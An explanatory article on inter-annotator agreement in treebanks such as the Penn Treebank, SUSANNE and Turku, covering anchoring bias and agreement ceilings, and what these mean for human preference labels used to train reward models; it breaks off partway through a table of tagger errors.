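# Agreement between annotators as a limit on gold-standard labels: what treebanks show about human preference data

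## What do treebanks and preference datasets record, and what does agreement show?

Many language-processing systems learn from labels that people assigned by hand, and researchers score the systems by how often they reproduce such labels. A gold standard is a set of labels that researchers treat as correct for this training and scoring. Annotators, the people who assign the labels, sometimes label the same item differently when they work separately. Research teams therefore give some items to two or more annotators and count how often the labels match. They use the result, called inter-annotator agreement, to judge the quality of the labels and often to estimate the highest score any system could reach on them.

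Linguists have worked this way for decades on treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. AI developers now do much the same with preference data, where people record which of two AI responses is better. It is easy to use the same agreement calculations for both, although the annotators answer very different questions.

### A sentence in a treebank

The largest family of treebanks belongs to Universal Dependencies, an open project that applies one annotation scheme to many languages. Its November 2025 release contained 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*, and the release of May 2026 runs to 2.3 million sentences, as Zeman (2026), in *Universal Dependencies 2.18*, records. Annotators who follow the scheme give every word three things:

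- a part-of-speech tag, such as NOUN or VERB
- a head, which is the word it depends on
- a relation label, which names the role the word plays for its head

The scheme has 17 tags and 37 relations (*Counting trees*, 2025). Every word has exactly one head in the sentence except the root, usually the main verb, which has none.

Lecture slides from Stanford (2024) contain a convenient five-word example, "Scientists count whales from space". Suppose that Annotator A takes it to be about satellites and draws this tree, in which each word hangs from its head:

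```
count (VERB, root)
├── Scientists (NOUN, nsubj)
├── whales (NOUN, obj)
└── space (NOUN, obl)
    └── from (ADP, case)
```

"Scientists" is the subject (*nsubj*) of "count", and "whales" is its object (*obj*). Universal Dependencies' *obl* guideline covers the last two words. A noun that modifies a verb through a preposition takes the relation *obl*, and the preposition (tagged ADP) attaches to the noun with the relation *case*.

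Annotator B attaches the phrase "from space" to "whales", so that the animals themselves come from space:

```
count (VERB, root)
├── Scientists (NOUN, nsubj)
└── whales (NOUN, obj)
    └── space (NOUN, nmod)
        └── from (ADP, case)
```

The relation changes with the head, because a noun that modifies another noun takes nmod under Universal Dependencies' *nmod* guideline. The two analyses compare word by word as follows.

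| Word | Tag (A and B) | A: head, relation | B: head, relation | Same head? | Same head and relation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | NOUN | count, nsubj | count, nsubj | yes | yes |
| count | VERB | none, root | none, root | yes | yes |
| whales | NOUN | count, obj | count, obj | yes | yes |
| from | ADP | space, case | space, case | yes | yes |
| space | NOUN | count, obl | whales, nmod | no | no |

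Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. A and B agree on the tags of all five words, or 100%, and on the heads of four, or 80%. The share of words with matching heads is called the unlabelled attachment score. The labelled attachment score counts a word only if both head and relation match, and here it is also 80%.

The unlabelled and labelled attachment scores differ when annotators agree on a word's head but not on its relation. An Annotator C might draw the same tree as A but label "space" as advmod, a relation that Universal Dependencies keeps for adverbs such as "there". A and C would then have an unlabelled score of 100% and a labelled score of 80%.

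These are percentages of words, and the percentages of sentences with identical trees would be lower. A and B agree on 80% of the heads but still disagree about what the sentence means. If two annotators agreed on 95% of words and their disagreements were independent of one another, they would produce identical trees for only about 36% of twenty-word sentences.

### What a parser does, and how researchers score it

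A parser is a program that takes a plain sentence and returns a tree like the ones above. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes one common design, in which the program scores every possible pairing of a word with a head, turns those scores into probabilities, and searches for the best-scoring tree. For "space", it compares "count" and "whales" as possible heads. A separate component then chooses a relation for each link. Developers train the parser by adjusting its internal weights until it gives high probability to the heads that annotators chose in the treebank.

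They test the parser on sentences held back from training and compare its trees with the gold standard, using the same two attachment scores. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Book me the flight through Houston", the parser gets both the head and the relation right for four of the six words and only the head right for one more, so its labelled score is 4/6 and its unlabelled score is 5/6. Jurafsky and Martin reject counting only perfectly parsed sentences, because most sentences would count as wrong and the measure would be too pessimistic to guide development.

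If A's tree were the gold standard for the whale sentence and a parser returned B's tree, the parser would score 80% on both measures, the same as the agreement between the two annotators. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) used the same measures for people and parsers so that they could compare the results directly.

### Preference labels and ratings

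A preference label records which of two AI responses a person judged to be better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from its annotator guidelines. The prompt asks for the benefits of renewable energy sources. Response 1 mentions climate change and adds that moving away from fossil fuels would reduce air and water pollution and so benefit public health. Response 2 is about as long and covers clean energy, lower emissions and conserving resources for future generations. The guidelines give the answer as "Response 1 is better than Response 2" and justify it tentatively ("One could consider") by pointing to Response 1's additional information about the transition to renewables.

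Annotators in that project chose among seven options. Six ranged from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), and the seventh was for pairs in which neither response was valid. The team did not include a tie option because it wanted annotators to look closely at small differences.

A rating is a person's score for a single response on a fixed scale. The same annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on five-point scales before they compared the two. An annotator could give two responses about renewable energy a 3 for helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4, and still prefer the first, so a preference label can hold information that a pair of ratings lacks. In the project's data, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

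Raw agreement is calculated the same way for these labels as for trees. If two annotators judge ten pairs and favour the same response in seven, they agree on 70%. As with attachment scores, the figure depends on what counts as a match. Labels of −1 and −2 both favour Response 1, so they match if only direction counts, but not if strength counts too. With two options, annotators who picked at random would agree about half the time, so researchers often report chance-corrected statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha instead.

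Treebank teams usually settle a disagreement by adjudication, in which someone decides on one final analysis. Wang and colleagues instead averaged the labels. They collected three to five labels for most pairs, kept the three closest to one another, and rounded their average. For example, labels of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to 0. This meant a tie, which annotators could not choose, and the team left such pairs out of training.

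Developers still pay for human labels on a large scale. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They point out that a program can check a maths answer against a known result but cannot verify in the same way that a story is engaging.

### From labels to reward models and scores

Developers train a reward model on preference labels so that it can give any response a score. The model scores both responses in each labelled pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference *d* between the scores into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), that a person would prefer the first response. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose. This penalty is 0.31 if the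 chosen response led by one point and 1.31 if it trailed by one point. Training makes small adjustments to the model to reduce the penalty, and over thousands of pairs these raise the scores of the kinds of response that annotators choose.

Developers next train a second model, the one that will answer users, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a penalty keeps this second model from changing too much during training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs, a method that the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also covers. Either way, the annotators' choices affect how the finished system responds.

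Ratings are a simpler way to score AI systems. Evaluators give several systems the same prompts, ask people to rate each response, and compare the systems' average ratings. Developers can also train a reward model to predict the ratings directly.

Preference labels also serve as the gold standard for testing reward models. RewardBench, a test set used in HelpSteer2-Preference, has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A reward model gets an item right if it gives the chosen response the higher score. Its accuracy is therefore its raw agreement with the labels, just as a parser's attachment score is its agreement with a treebank.

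### Reliability and validity

Agreement measures whether another annotator would give the same label (reliability), not whether the label is right (validity). Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz made this distinction in their 1993 account of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of over 4.5 million words of American English. "Consistency, while desirable, tells us nothing about the validity of the annotators' corrections," they wrote. They therefore compared their annotators' part-of-speech tags both with one another and with a benchmark version, which they had carefully corrected by hand under the project's rules.

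The whale sentence shows why they needed both comparisons. If A had made B's mistake, the two would have agreed on every tag, head and relation, but both would have misread the sentence as saying the whales were in space. This can easily happen when annotators correct a parser's output instead of annotating from scratch. If the parser attaches a phrase wrongly and neither annotator notices, they agree on the error. Berzak and colleagues call this agreement spurious.

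The same thing can happen with preferences. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines put following instructions ahead of formatting, and one prompt in them asks for a five-day surfing trip to Portugal. Suppose one response is a well-formatted plan for four days and the other is a sound but plainly formatted plan for five. Two hurried annotators might both choose the four-day plan, in which case they would agree completely but both be wrong under the guidelines.

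In other cases the rules leave more room for interpretation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. An annotator who always reads it as "informative" can give consistent answers and still not measure what the developers had in mind. A treebank team can at least consult its guidelines on where a phrase attaches, but the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines reserve "slightly better" for differences that are minor "or a matter of personal preference", so it is less clear what would count as an error.

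If each item has a single right label, two annotators who choose different labels cannot both be right. When they agree on a share *X* of the items, their average accuracy can be at most (1 + *X*)/2. For A and B, who agree on 80% of the items, that maximum is 90%. Their agreement does not guarantee a minimum accuracy, because they may both be wrong on every item they agree about.

### The claim about a ceiling

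Researchers often make the stronger claim that if people agree only *X*% of the time, no system can score above *X*%. For the whale sentence, this would mean that no parser could be expected to get more than 80% of the heads right.

Versions of the claim differ in what they use as *X*. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of programs that mark simple noun phrases, *X* is each annotator's agreement with an existing treebank, which is an effective upper bound for any system trained on that annotator's work. Berzak and colleagues write more cautiously that agreement among people can help estimate upper limits for computational methods. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses the spread of labels each item received to compute a ceiling for programs that label emotions, with separate groups of annotators for setting the ceiling and for scoring.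 It treats a score above the ceiling as a reason to check for an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, not as evidence that the program is superhuman.

*In Search of a Dataset for Handwritten Optical Music Recognition*, a 2017 paper on reading handwritten music by computer, uses average agreement between annotators as the upper bound on a system's score. According to the paper, a system that scores higher may be fitted too closely to the particular labels used to check it, or it may have learned to compensate for the annotators' mistakes.

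## How did treebank teams measure agreement, and what did they find?

The Penn Treebank team measured agreement at the start of its project because it had to decide whether annotators should tag every word's part of speech by hand or correct the output of PARTS, an automatic tagger that Kenneth Church had developed at AT&T Bell Labs. Marcus and colleagues summarised the experiment in their 1993 account of the corpus. Marcus, Santorini and Magerman (1990) described it in more detail in *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English*.

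### The Penn tagging experiment

All four annotators had completed at least a year of graduate study in linguistics. One had designed the tag set, and three have the same initials as the 1990 report's authors. They trained for fifteen hours on correcting tags and six hours on tagging by hand. The team chose eight samples of about 2,000 words each from the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English. The samples covered government documents, natural science, science fiction and humorous novels. Each annotator tagged four samples by hand, then corrected PARTS's tags in the other four.

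The four annotators formed six pairs. For each sample, the team counted the words that each pair tagged differently, which gave 24 disagreement rates for each method. It also compared each annotator's tags with the benchmark version to calculate error rates.

| | Tagging by hand | Correcting | Correcting, one text left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
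| Lowest and highest disagreement | 4.2–11.2% | 2.7–8.3% | 2.7–4.6% |
| Average error against the benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% | 3.0% (1990) or 3.4% (1993) |
| Average time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes | |

The last column leaves out a scientific text in which one symbol stood for chemical and other formulas. The guidelines had no rule for the symbol, so the annotators made different choices and repeated them each time it appeared. That missing rule, in one of four texts, raised the average disagreement from 3.5% to 4.1%.

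Correcting did better on every measure, but the design favoured it somewhat. The annotators had more than twice as much training in correcting, and they did all their hand tagging first, so they had more practice by the time they started correcting. The texts they corrected may also have been easier for them, since PARTS made fewer mistakes on those texts. The 1993 article states that PARTS disagreed with the benchmark on 9.6% of words and the corrected version on 5.4%, but a table in the 1990 report shows that both figures belong to the texts that annotators tagged by hand. On the texts they actually corrected, PARTS started at 7.8% and the annotators brought this down to 4.0%.

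The team chose to correct automatic output and had corrected more than 400,000 words by the time of the 1990 report. Berzak and colleagues recount that treebank projects for German, French and Arabic later started from automatic output too.

### Where the 97% figure came from

In the Penn experiment, annotators agreed on 92.8% of words when they tagged by hand and on 95.9% when they corrected the output of the PARTS tagger, or 96.5% without the text full of formulas. Many researchers came to believe that people get only about 97% of part-of-speech tags right. The 97% comes from the corpus documentation, not the experiment. The documentation estimated that 3% of the tags were wrong.

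That estimate describes the finished corpus, which is different from agreement between annotators. If two annotators each label 97% of words correctly and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.1%, of the words. They will agree only slightly more often than that, because they will occasionally make the same mistake on the same word.

Published agreement figures fell on both sides of 97%. In *Definitional, personal, and mechanical constraints on part of speech annotation performance*, Babarczy, Carroll and Sampson (2006) recall that when Church reviewed the figures in 1992, they ranged from 95% to 99%, and he thought 95% was more realistic. In a 1999 experiment, Voutilainen found initial agreement of 99.08% with a set of about 180 tags.

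The 97% figure mattered because automatic taggers reached it. In 2003, a version of the Stanford tagger scored 97.24% on Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank. Nobody had measured the human level on that text, but anyone who assumed it was 97% could conclude that tagging English news was solved.

### Agreement on whole trees

Researchers had even less evidence about agreement on sentence structure. In 2016, Berzak and colleagues reported what they believed were the first measurements of agreement on syntax for the Wall Street Journal sentences, which had been the standard test for English parsers for more than twenty years. Earlier studies had estimated agreement on other English texts, but in most of them a parser's output could have influenced the annotators.

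Their annotators were five MIT students, three majoring in linguistics and two in engineering with a minor in linguistics. The students had trained for two months and then had spent five months building a treebank together, each annotating about 800 sentences and reviewing about as many. They met every week to discuss difficult cases. This was much more preparation than the 21 hours the Penn annotators received.

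For the agreement experiment, Berzak and colleagues drew 300 sentences at random from section 23 of the Wall Street Journal corpus, which researchers traditionally reserve for testing. Two students annotated each sentence from scratch, without seeing any automatic output or each other's work. Two others then each reviewed one of the annotations and corrected what they took to be errors. The reviewers also worked separately, so they could remove slips without making the two versions artificially alike. The students used the Penn tags for parts of speech and the first version of the Universal Dependencies guidelines for the trees.

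| Two annotations match on | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tag | 94.78% | 95.65% |
| Head | 93.07% | 94.17% |
| Relation | 92.30% | 94.04% |
| Head and relation | 88.32% | 90.33% |

Having a second person review each version removed only about a sixth of the disagreements over tags, over heads, and over heads with relations. The sentences average 24 words, so at 90.33% agreement the two reviewed versions still differ on about two words per sentence.

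When tagging from scratch, the students agreed on 94.78% of tags, compared with 92.8% for the Penn annotators. Berzak and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to experience, because the Penn annotators had done little work before their experiment. The texts also differed.

Automatic systems of the time scored about as high as these human figures, or higher. The Stanford tagger scored 97.24%, compared with the students' 95.65%. Parsers from 2015 and 2016 found the right head for 94.26% and 94.61% of words in section 23, while the students agreed on 94.17%. These comparisons are loose because the parsers learned from and were tested against trees that a program had converted from the Penn annotation into an older dependency scheme, and because a system can learn the patterns in a particular gold standard, which two people working separately cannot do. Berzak and colleagues concluded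 that parsing of English news "may be reaching human agreement levels". They warned that their figures were not an upper bound on what people could achieve, because more training, better guidelines or automatic checks might raise them.

### Anchoring

Berzak and colleagues did not show these annotators parser output because they wanted to avoid anchoring, in which a suggested answer biases the person checking it. Tversky and Kahneman described the effect in a 1974 study of numerical estimates. Psychologists later found that it affects experts too, though less strongly.

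Anchoring makes the Penn result harder to interpret, because some of the extra agreement among people correcting the same tagger output may have been spurious. The comparison with the benchmark suggests that many of the extra agreements were correct, but disagreement was 43% lower with correction, while error was only 26% lower.

To test for anchoring directly, Berzak and colleagues made three gold standards for 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For the human gold, one student annotated each sentence from scratch and a second reviewed the annotation. For the other two, a third student corrected the output of the Turbo parser and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis. They had to remove a mark beside each word if they approved its whole analysis, or write corrections after the mark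 if they did not, which made it hard to approve a word by overlooking it.

The researchers then scored both parsers against all three gold standards.

| Gold standard | Turbo, heads | RBG, heads | Turbo, heads and relations | RBG, heads and relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 87.29% | 87.19% | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 91.86% | 89.16% | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| Corrected RBG output | 88.65% | 91.22% | 84.42% | 87.87% |

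The parsers are nearly tied on the human gold standard. Each leads when the gold standard began as its own output, Turbo by 4.3 points and RBG by 3.5 points for heads and relations. A researcher comparing the parsers would reach a different conclusion with each gold standard, even though the sentences are the same and people had checked every word.

Each parser also scored higher on the gold made from the other parser's output than on the human gold, by 2.5 points on average. The two parsers gave the same head and relation to 87.3% of words. Reviewers apparently accepted some of these shared choices that someone starting from scratch would not have made. Gold made by correcting any parser's output may therefore inflate parsers' scores in general.

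Higher scores do not prove that the reviewers were wrong, because a parser might suggest a good analysis that the human annotator had missed. To check this, each sentence's fifth student, who had not worked on it, ranked the competing analyses wherever the gold standards differed, again without knowing where each came from. These judges preferred the human gold's choice of head in 64% of its 444 disagreements with the Turbo gold and 61% of its 435 disagreements with the RBG gold. They also tended to prefer its relations (61.5% and 58%, respectively) and its tags (64% and 57%), although the 57% preference was not statistically significant.

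The human gold was better overall, but the judges preferred the corrected Turbo output on more than a third of the disputed heads. If they were right every time, the human gold had the better head for 284 words and the Turbo gold for 160, a difference of 124 words, or 1.8% of the sample. Turbo's score for heads was 4.6 points higher on the Turbo gold than on the human gold, so starting from the parser's output inflated Turbo's score by more than it lowered the quality of the annotation.

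Most of the loss in annotation quality came from suggestions that only one parser had made. When a reviewer had approved such a head and the human gold had a different one, judges preferred the gold head about 78% of the time. When both parsers had made the same suggestion, judges preferred the gold 58% of the time for heads and about 52% for tags and relations, close to an even split. Berzak and colleagues therefore proposed that people review the analyses on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

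### Studies that found little harm

Babarczy and colleagues had looked for a similar bias ten years earlier and found little. Two of them, Babarczy and Sampson, tagged extracts from informal British writing, such as letters and reports, with a detailed scheme of 333 tags. They used three methods: tagging by hand, choosing from the tags a dictionary listed for each word, and correcting an automatic tagger that proposed one tag per word.

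When both annotators used the dictionary, they agreed on 97.4% of items in a sample of about 6,000 words. When one used the dictionary and the other tagged by hand, they agreed on 95.5% of one text and 97.0% of another. Almost all of this drop came from fine distinctions, such as whether a verb can take an object. With a coarser set of 160 tags, agreement was 98.0% when both used the dictionary, and 97.8% and 97.9% when only one did.

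When one annotator used the dictionary and the other corrected the automatic tagger's output, agreement on the coarser tags fell to 96.3% for one text and 95.4% for the other. Babarczy and colleagues traced much of this to systematic differences between the tagger and their scheme. For instance, the tagger could label a word like "disturbing" as an adjective, while the scheme always treated it as a participle. When they excluded such cases, agreement rose to 98.1% and 97.3%. They concluded that annotators can resist a tagger's mistakes, at least when the tagger chooses among tags that the scheme allows for the word.

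That exclusion affects the result a good deal, because it removed between 41% and 49% of the disagreements. Babarczy and colleagues regarded these cases as closer to a clash between two schemes than to ordinary tagging errors. But the annotators were supposed to apply only one of the schemes, and someone who leaves "disturbing" as an adjective because the tagger proposed it has arguably been anchored. The study also had no benchmark or outside judges, so its main evidence about accuracy was agreement between the two annotators. Both knew the scheme about as well as anyone ever had, which probably made them harder to mislead than most annotators.

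The gain in speed was much clearer. The two annotators took 315 and 325 minutes to tag 3,000 words by hand, and 90 and 109 minutes to correct the tagger's output. Correction was about three times as fast, which gave most large projects a strong reason to use it.

A more recent paper, *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), also compared fully manual dependency annotation with correction of a high-accuracy parser's output. Correction was faster and more consistent, with no loss of quality found. Anchoring would also make annotations more consistent, so the gain in consistency is weak evidence on its own and the finding about quality matters more.

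The quality of the parser may explain part of the contrast with Berzak and colleagues. They deliberately used parsers trained on web text to annotate a different kind of text, and on the learner essays these parsers matched the human gold standard on only about 82% of heads and relations. A better parser leaves fewer mistakes for a reviewer to miss. Anchoring may well be a small problem when suggestions are nearly always right and a serious one when they are often wrong, but none of these studies tested this by varying the accuracy of the suggestions.

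### German and Czech

Brants measured agreement on NEGRA, a corpus of German newspaper text, in *Inter-annotator Agreement for a German Newspaper Corpus* (2000). Two annotations of the corpus matched on 98.6% of part-of-speech tags and had a labelled F-score of 92.4% for sentence structure. This F-score combines the share of the first annotator's labelled structures that the second also marked with the share of the second's that the first marked. It counts structures, while an attachment score counts words, so the 92.4% does not show that NEGRA's annotators agreed more than the MIT students, who scored 90.33%. The NEGRA team discussed the differences and cleaned the data several times to produce a common final version.

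The team behind the Prague Dependency Treebank, a large Czech corpus, also had two people tag each file, according to its *Manual for Morphological Annotation*. The annotators had no annotation guidelines, so the team relied on software that analysed each word in isolation and on the Czech grammar the annotators had learned at secondary school. A program listed every word the two had tagged differently, and a single annotator resolved the differences.

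The Prague researchers later added information about meaning, and agreement on some of it was much lower. In one task, two annotators looked at more than 600 plural nouns, including the Czech words for "eyes", "parents" and "shoes", and decided whether each referred to a pair or group. They agreed on 75.1% of them. The team had chosen nouns for which the question was likely to arise, so this figure includes few of the easy cases that raise an average over all the words in a text.

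Mikulová and Štěpánek's *Ways of Evaluation of the Annotators* describes how Prague researchers working on a parallel Czech and English treebank measured each annotator's error rate and performance, as well as agreement between annotators.

### Finnish

The Turku Dependency Treebank contains 204,399 words and punctuation marks of Finnish text. Two people independently annotated each sentence, a program merged their trees and showed both analyses wherever they differed, and the whole team met to settle the differences (Haverinen, Nyblom and colleagues, 2013, *Building the essential resources for Finnish*).

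For most of the treebank, one annotator corrected a parser's output while the other annotated from scratch. The two could not both accept the same parser mistake, which offers some protection against spurious agreement. In an earlier test of the method, the team found that beginners could benefit from the parser's suggestions, while a very experienced annotator worked faster but slightly less accurately. Overall, the team saw no notable effect.

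Haverinen and colleagues report an average of 91.3% for heads and relations together. This figure compares each annotator with the merged version, not with the other annotator, and agreement between the two annotators was lower. *A Dependency-based Analysis of Treebank Annotation Errors*, by Haverinen, Ginter and colleagues, covers an earlier stage of the project, when the average was 89.6%. At least one annotator differed from the merged version on 15,548 of 82,244 words (18.9%), so both had chosen the merged analysis for only 81.1% of the words. The average can be near 90% while agreement is only slightly above 80% because the two annotators mostly make their mistakes on different words.

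Accuracy also varied widely among the five annotators. The most accurate matched the merged version on 95.9% of words and the least accurate on 71.8%, although the least accurate annotator did less than 3% of the work.

To estimate the quality of the finished treebank, the two best annotators each analysed 200 sentences that were new to them. The team discussed every difference between these new trees and the published ones, and found that the published trees were right for 97.6% of words. By this estimate, annotating everything twice had removed about 72% of the errors that a single annotator would have left. The true accuracy may be a little lower, since three people can all make the same mistake, or higher, because the sample left out the sentences that the two best annotators had analysed together.

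In *A Double-Blind Experiment On Interannotator Agreement* (2011), Voutilainen and Purtonen had two annotators label the same 2,039 words of Finnish fiction, news and Wikipedia text. At first the annotators agreed on the head and function of about 90% of the words. A program then marked the words on which they differed, along with some random words so that a mark would not give away a disagreement. Each annotator revised their own version without seeing the other's, and agreement rose to about 95%. After they discussed the remaining differences, it reached about 99%.

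Voutilainen and Purtonen compare that last figure with parser scores at the time, which were close to 90% for English and 70–80% for languages with richer word endings. The comparison supports their case for careful manual annotation, since it shows how many differences two people can resolve. It is weaker evidence of how well people do independently. The first-round figure of 90% is the better one to compare with the 90.33% for English, though the English annotators had the benefit of a review.

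All of these annotators had training. In a 2013 study that Berzak and colleagues cite, untrained people annotated French sentences from scratch, and their annotations matched an expert version on only 79% of words.

### Single annotation

Full double annotation like Turku's is unusual. Haverinen and colleagues point out that the Penn Treebank and many other treebanks had only one annotator per sentence after an initial training period. Researchers can therefore only estimate agreement across such a corpus from samples.

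The samples used to measure agreement on the Penn Treebank are very small. The project produced about 7 million words of tagged text and 3 million words marked with basic sentence structure between 1989 and 1996, according to Taylor, Marcus and Santorini in *The Penn Treebank*. The tagging experiment covered about 16,000 words, and the trees that the MIT students drew in 2016 covered 7,227. Each sample is roughly a quarter of one per cent of the corresponding total.

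Neither sample represents the project's ordinary work very well. The tagging experiment took place before the main annotation began and used a few highly qualified people. The MIT students drew their trees more than twenty years later, under a different scheme. Their 90.33% therefore measures how far trained people can agree about Wall Street Journal sentences, not how consistently the Penn annotators applied their own rules.

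The Penn team checked its trees another way, by having experienced annotators proofread more than a million words of parsed text at about 4,000 words an hour. Marcus and colleagues acknowledged that this pace allowed annotators to catch gross errors but left no time to check every attachment of a prepositional phrase, which is what separates the two readings of "Scientists count whales from space".

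## Why did expert linguists disagree about the same sentence?

Hurried proofreading explains some of the errors in the Penn Treebank, but annotators also disagree when they have time, long training and detailed rules. Babarczy and colleagues distinguished two possible reasons. The annotation rules may be vague enough to allow more than one label, or they may allow only one and an annotator fails to apply them.

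Babarczy and colleagues compare the problem to measuring the size of a cloud. A cloud has a fuzzy edge, so beyond a certain precision its volume is undefined, however good the instruments are. The instruments may reach their own limit much earlier, in which case a sharper definition of "edge" would not help. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because clouds exist independently of people, whereas the grammar of a text and the linguist's analysis of it are both part of human behaviour.

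### Two experts and 183 disagreements

Babarczy and colleagues tested which limit mattered more for part-of-speech tags using SUSANNE, a scheme for English that Sampson had published in a book of about 500 pages. The scheme's 333 tags include separate ones for surnames, town names and organisation names. Where linguists dispute how to analyse a construction, the scheme fixes one analysis by rule, because Sampson wanted every construction to have a predictable analysis. He does not claim that the chosen analysis is the correct one.

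Babarczy and Sampson agreed 97.4% of the time when they used the dictionary tool, which left 183 disagreements in about 6,000 words. More than half of these, 106, remained when the researchers reduced the 333 tags to 18 broad classes, so they did not depend on the scheme's finest distinctions. The team then looked for the cause of each disagreement.

| Cause | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
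| Missing information | 59 | 32.2% | "Medau" in "Medau Society" tagged as an organisation's name, when it was a man's surname |
| Slips and misjudgements | 53 | 29.0% | "to" in "to Norman" tagged as if it came before a verb, as in "to go" |
| Participles | 29 | 15.8% | "training" tagged as a noun by one annotator and a verb form by the other |
| Experimental set-up | 21 | 11.5% | a word skipped by accident in the software |
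| Vague or inconsistent scheme | 15 | 8.2% | "A.G.M." tagged as a name by one annotator and a common noun by the other |
| Gaps in the dictionary or list of idioms | 6 | 3.3% | "navy" in "navy linen trousers", which the dictionary listed only in its military sense |

Proper names were 25 of the 59 cases of missing information. A name can pass from a person to an organisation and then to a building, so SUSANNE tags a name by its original bearer. The Medau Society promotes a form of exercise named after the man who pioneered it, so "Medau" is tagged as a surname. This rule gives every name a single right tag, but only someone who knows the name's history can apply it. Another 11 cases were abbreviations, such as HNC (Higher National Certificate), which one annotator took for an organisation.

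Some slips were careless, while others broke rules that almost anyone might forget. In "worth four or five years of experience", SUSANNE treats "worth" as a preposition, but one annotator tagged it as an adjective. In "1992–93", SUSANNE treats the first number as a year and the second as an ordinary number, under a clause that Babarczy and colleagues call easy to overlook. Expertise may also encourage some mistakes. Babarczy and colleagues remark that experienced linguists are often tempted to trust their own knowledge of a verb instead of checking the dictionary.

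Only 15 disagreements came from the scheme itself, meaning that both annotators could defend their choice under its rules. Ten of these arose because one passage of the manual implies that an acronym like A.G.M. (annual general meeting) is a name and another implies that it is a common noun, a contradiction that a single new rule could resolve.

Babarczy and colleagues concluded that people's ability to apply the scheme limited agreement more than the precision of its definitions did. Vague or inconsistent rules caused about 9% of the disagreements, or 2.5 per thousand words, excluding 21 cases that came from the set-up.

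The scheme's 9% share of the disagreements depends on how one counts the participles. SUSANNE leaves the choice between noun and verb form to an agreed dictionary. The dictionary the annotators used listed both tags for many words, without definitions or examples. Babarczy and colleagues blame the dictionary and expect a better one to solve the problem. But during the experiment the annotators had no rule for tagging "training", which is much the same as having a vague scheme. If the participles and the six dictionary gaps count against the scheme, its share rises to 31%. Both figures also depend on Sampson's judgement, and he was applying rules he had written. Even if the scheme's share is 31%, slips and missing information caused more than two-thirds of the disagreements.

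### Phrases and clauses

The two annotators later repeated the exercise with sentence structure. In *Definitional and human constraints on structural annotation of English*, Sampson and Babarczy (2008) again found that following a well-defined scheme was harder than making a scheme well defined. They also reported two findings that had not emerged from the work on part-of-speech tags.

One reason expert linguists disagreed is that English sentences are often structurally ambiguous in ways that make no practical difference. In "She opened an account at the bank", an annotator can attach "at the bank" to "opened" or to "account". The trees differ, but both describe the same event. Reading the surrounding text would probably not help, since the writer had no reason to have either structure in mind.

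Sampson and Babarczy also found that classifying the functions of the parts of a clause, such as being its subject or indicating when or where something happened, was strikingly more problematic than any other area they examined. They thought this area was particularly significant for how people use language.

### Errors in the Penn Treebank

The SUSANNE studies involved two specialists and a scheme built for precision. The Penn Treebank was a much larger project with less emphasis on precision, and its mistakes have a different mix of causes. Blaheta, in *Handling noisy training and testing data*, a paper from 2002, sorted them by what it would take to correct them:

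- **Type A** errors are ones a program can find and fix. In "started by the dealers", the guidelines put the tag for the logical subject on "the dealers", but some annotators put it on the whole phrase "by the dealers". Their intention is obvious, so a program can move the tag.
- **Type B** errors also have a clear correction, but a person has to confirm it. An annotator tagged "hit" in a phrase about a company "hard hit by" something as a past tense, although it is a participle. The two forms look the same, so a program can only suggest places to check.
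- **Type C** errors are inconsistencies that the guidelines do not resolve. Some annotators always tagged "ago" as an adverb and others sometimes tagged it as a preposition. Nobody can correct these until the project decides what the right tag is.

Type A and B disagreements arise when annotators fail to apply a rule, and Type C disagreements arise when there is no rule to apply. Babarczy and colleagues note that this division matches their own distinction.

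Blaheta then ran a program that labels the functions of phrases, such as subject or time, on one section of the treebank and examined where its output differed from the gold standard. The program alone was at fault in 44% of these cases, and in another 20% it had received a faulty parse. The treebank was definitely wrong in 18%, 13% were Type C inconsistencies, and in 6% the guidelines did not clearly favour either answer.

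Mistakes by the annotators (18%) and unclear guidelines (19%) were about equally common, whereas Babarczy and colleagues attributed far fewer cases to the scheme than to the annotators. The subject matter may explain part of this difference, since Blaheta studied function labels, which Sampson and Babarczy found hardest to define. Blaheta's method also matters, because it could only find treebank errors where the program disagreed with the treebank, so any error they shared went unnoticed.

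Like Blaheta before him, Christopher Manning started from a program's errors. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), he asked why taggers for English news had stalled at about 97.3% accuracy. He sorted 100 of the Stanford tagger's errors on the Wall Street Journal text into seven classes.

| Why the tagger and the gold standard differed | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The word was in the training data, but never with this tag | 4.5% |
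| The word was not in the training data | 4.5% |
| The tagger could plausibly have got it right | 16.0% |
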